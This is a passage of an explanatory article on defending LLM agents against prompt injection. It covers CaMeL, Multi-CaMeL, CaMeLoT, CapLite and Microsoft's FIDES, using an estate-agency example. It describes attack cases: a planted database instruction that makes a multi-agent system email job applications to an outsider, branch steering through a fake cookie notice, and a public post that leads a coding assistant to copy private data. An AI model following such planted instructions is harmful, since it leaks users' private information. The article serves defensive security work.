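Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The interpreter enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one. If the estate agency trusted every address at a large email provider because many tenants use it, an attacker could open an account there. This would be the same kind of mistake as permitting the Teams service in EchoLeak.

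A policy can also be too strict, so that the assistant keeps asking for approval. CaMeL's developers list this as a limitation, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that users may habitually approve risky actions without reviewing them. An employee who has approved 50 genuine addresses this week may well approve the attacker's. The agency could reduce the number of requests by letting the assistant write to tenants already in its records without asking. When the assistant does ask for approval of a new address, it could show where the address came from.

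### Several agents working together

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when agents pass work to each other. In their example, a user asks the system to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent reads the applications from a database, an orchestrator summarises them, and another agent sends the message. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send a copy to an outside address.

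Each agent ran CaMeL, and the first two followed their plans correctly. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted sentence, into its instruction to the third agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model treated the planted sentence as part of a trusted request and added an email to the attacker. All the attacks in the table above that got past CaMeL worked this way.

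Multi-CaMeL sends the instruction and the data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. This stopped the remaining attacks and lowered the share of completed AssetOpsBench tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. A company that connects several assistants therefore can't assume that the combined system is secure just because each assistant is secure on its own.

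### Where the design acts in the chain

A filter changes how often a model follows injected text, whereas CaMeL limits what an attacker can achieve when the quarantined model follows it. The quarantined model is as likely to follow injected text as before. CaMeL still lowers the attack success rate on AgentDojo, because the benchmark counts an attack only when the attacker's goal is met. A test that counted every time the quarantined model followed an injection might show no benefit.

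The earlier example of the estate agency's yearly loss shows why the difference matters. It assumed that a third of successful injections reach the bank details. Suppose a design like CaMeL lowers that third to one in 30. (This figure is invented too.)

| Countermeasure | Yearly loss with 5 attempts | Yearly loss with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | €3,200 | €28,900 |
| Filter A (halves the success rate of each attempt) | €1,600 | €21,100 |
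| Restricted design | €320 | €2,890 |

Unlike the filter, the design reduces the loss by the same 90% in both cases. This holds only if the one case in 30 comes from fixed features of the system, such as a policy that allows too much. If the attacker could get past the policy by chance, for example when a tired employee approves a request, more attempts would weaken this protection too.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives a more general reason for limiting what injected text can do. He argues that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised queries that cured SQL injection, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text. Training the model to ignore commands in data, or marking the data, adds a distinction that the model doesn't inherently make. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks prompt injection may never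 have a complete cure. He wants developers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions, and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on this approach. He suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a task if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Filters and monitoring can still help. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures can reveal them. A call that CaMeL's policy refuses would be a useful warning.

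### Tasks that strict separation rules out

People want agents because agents can respond to what they read, and CaMeL restricts this ability. It can add the action items in a colleague's email to a to-do list, because the plan is clear in advance and the items are only data, but it can't carry out whatever the email asks, because the privileged model would have to read the email to plan the work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental limit of designs that separate the two models.

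In June 2025, researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organisations openly accepted this trade-off. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that their designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks in return for security. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the work. The estate agency's assistant mostly summarises mail and sends standard documents, so a fixed plan would often be enough. A research assistant that follows one source to the next would lose much more. A company could also run two assistants, a restricted one with access to private data and a flexible one without it.

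Separation can also save employees' time, because nobody has to approve an action that fixed rules can show is safe. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* claims this as one of the benefits of this kind of tracking. Tests such as AgentDojo count only finished tasks, so they don't measure the time saved.

### Successors and releases in 2026

Several research groups have tried to fix weaknesses in CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues developed CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan before it runs. For example, a company's security team may require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omitted that approval, CaMeL would detect the problem only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects the omission in advance and prompts the privileged model to correct the plan.

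Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without the restriction. Attackers could still steer the agents within the plan, which the researchers call branch steering. For instance, an advertisement could look like a cookie notice and lead to a malicious site. Policies offer little help against this because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

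Nakayama's CapLite is simpler than CaMeL. It allows an action that changes something only if the user's request names everyone and everything the action affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 AgentDojo runs, and CapLite used 18% as much text as CaMeL while completing slightly more tasks under attack (29.0% compared with 27.2%). But it would refuse to send Bob his document, because his address appears only in the notes.

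Garby and colleagues addressed the missing proof by building an agent on a small programming language and proving, with computer-checked proofs, that the language prevents forbidden flows of information. The guarantee still allows some information to leak through whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and the agent was about as useful as CaMeL run without its policies.

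Microsoft took the clearest step towards everyday use in May 2026, when it released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a set of tools for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and fixed rules use the labels to decide what the agent may do. It is related to CaMeL but is a separate design. Foerster and colleagues explain that the FIDES planner chooses one action at a time, without seeing untrusted results, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole program first. Microsoft has also built prototypes for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot CLI. In one of its examples, an attacker posts a question in a public project to make the assistant copy information from a private one.

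The feature's release doesn't show how many companies use it. A sponsored article from 2026, SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, claims that no version of CaMeL is ready for production and that no mainstream software for running agents has adopted it. The estate agency probably can't buy CaMeL as a finished product, but it can ask its supplier for a simple rule based on the same idea, that the assistant may send a tenant's documents only to the address in that tenant's file, regardless of any instructions in an email.
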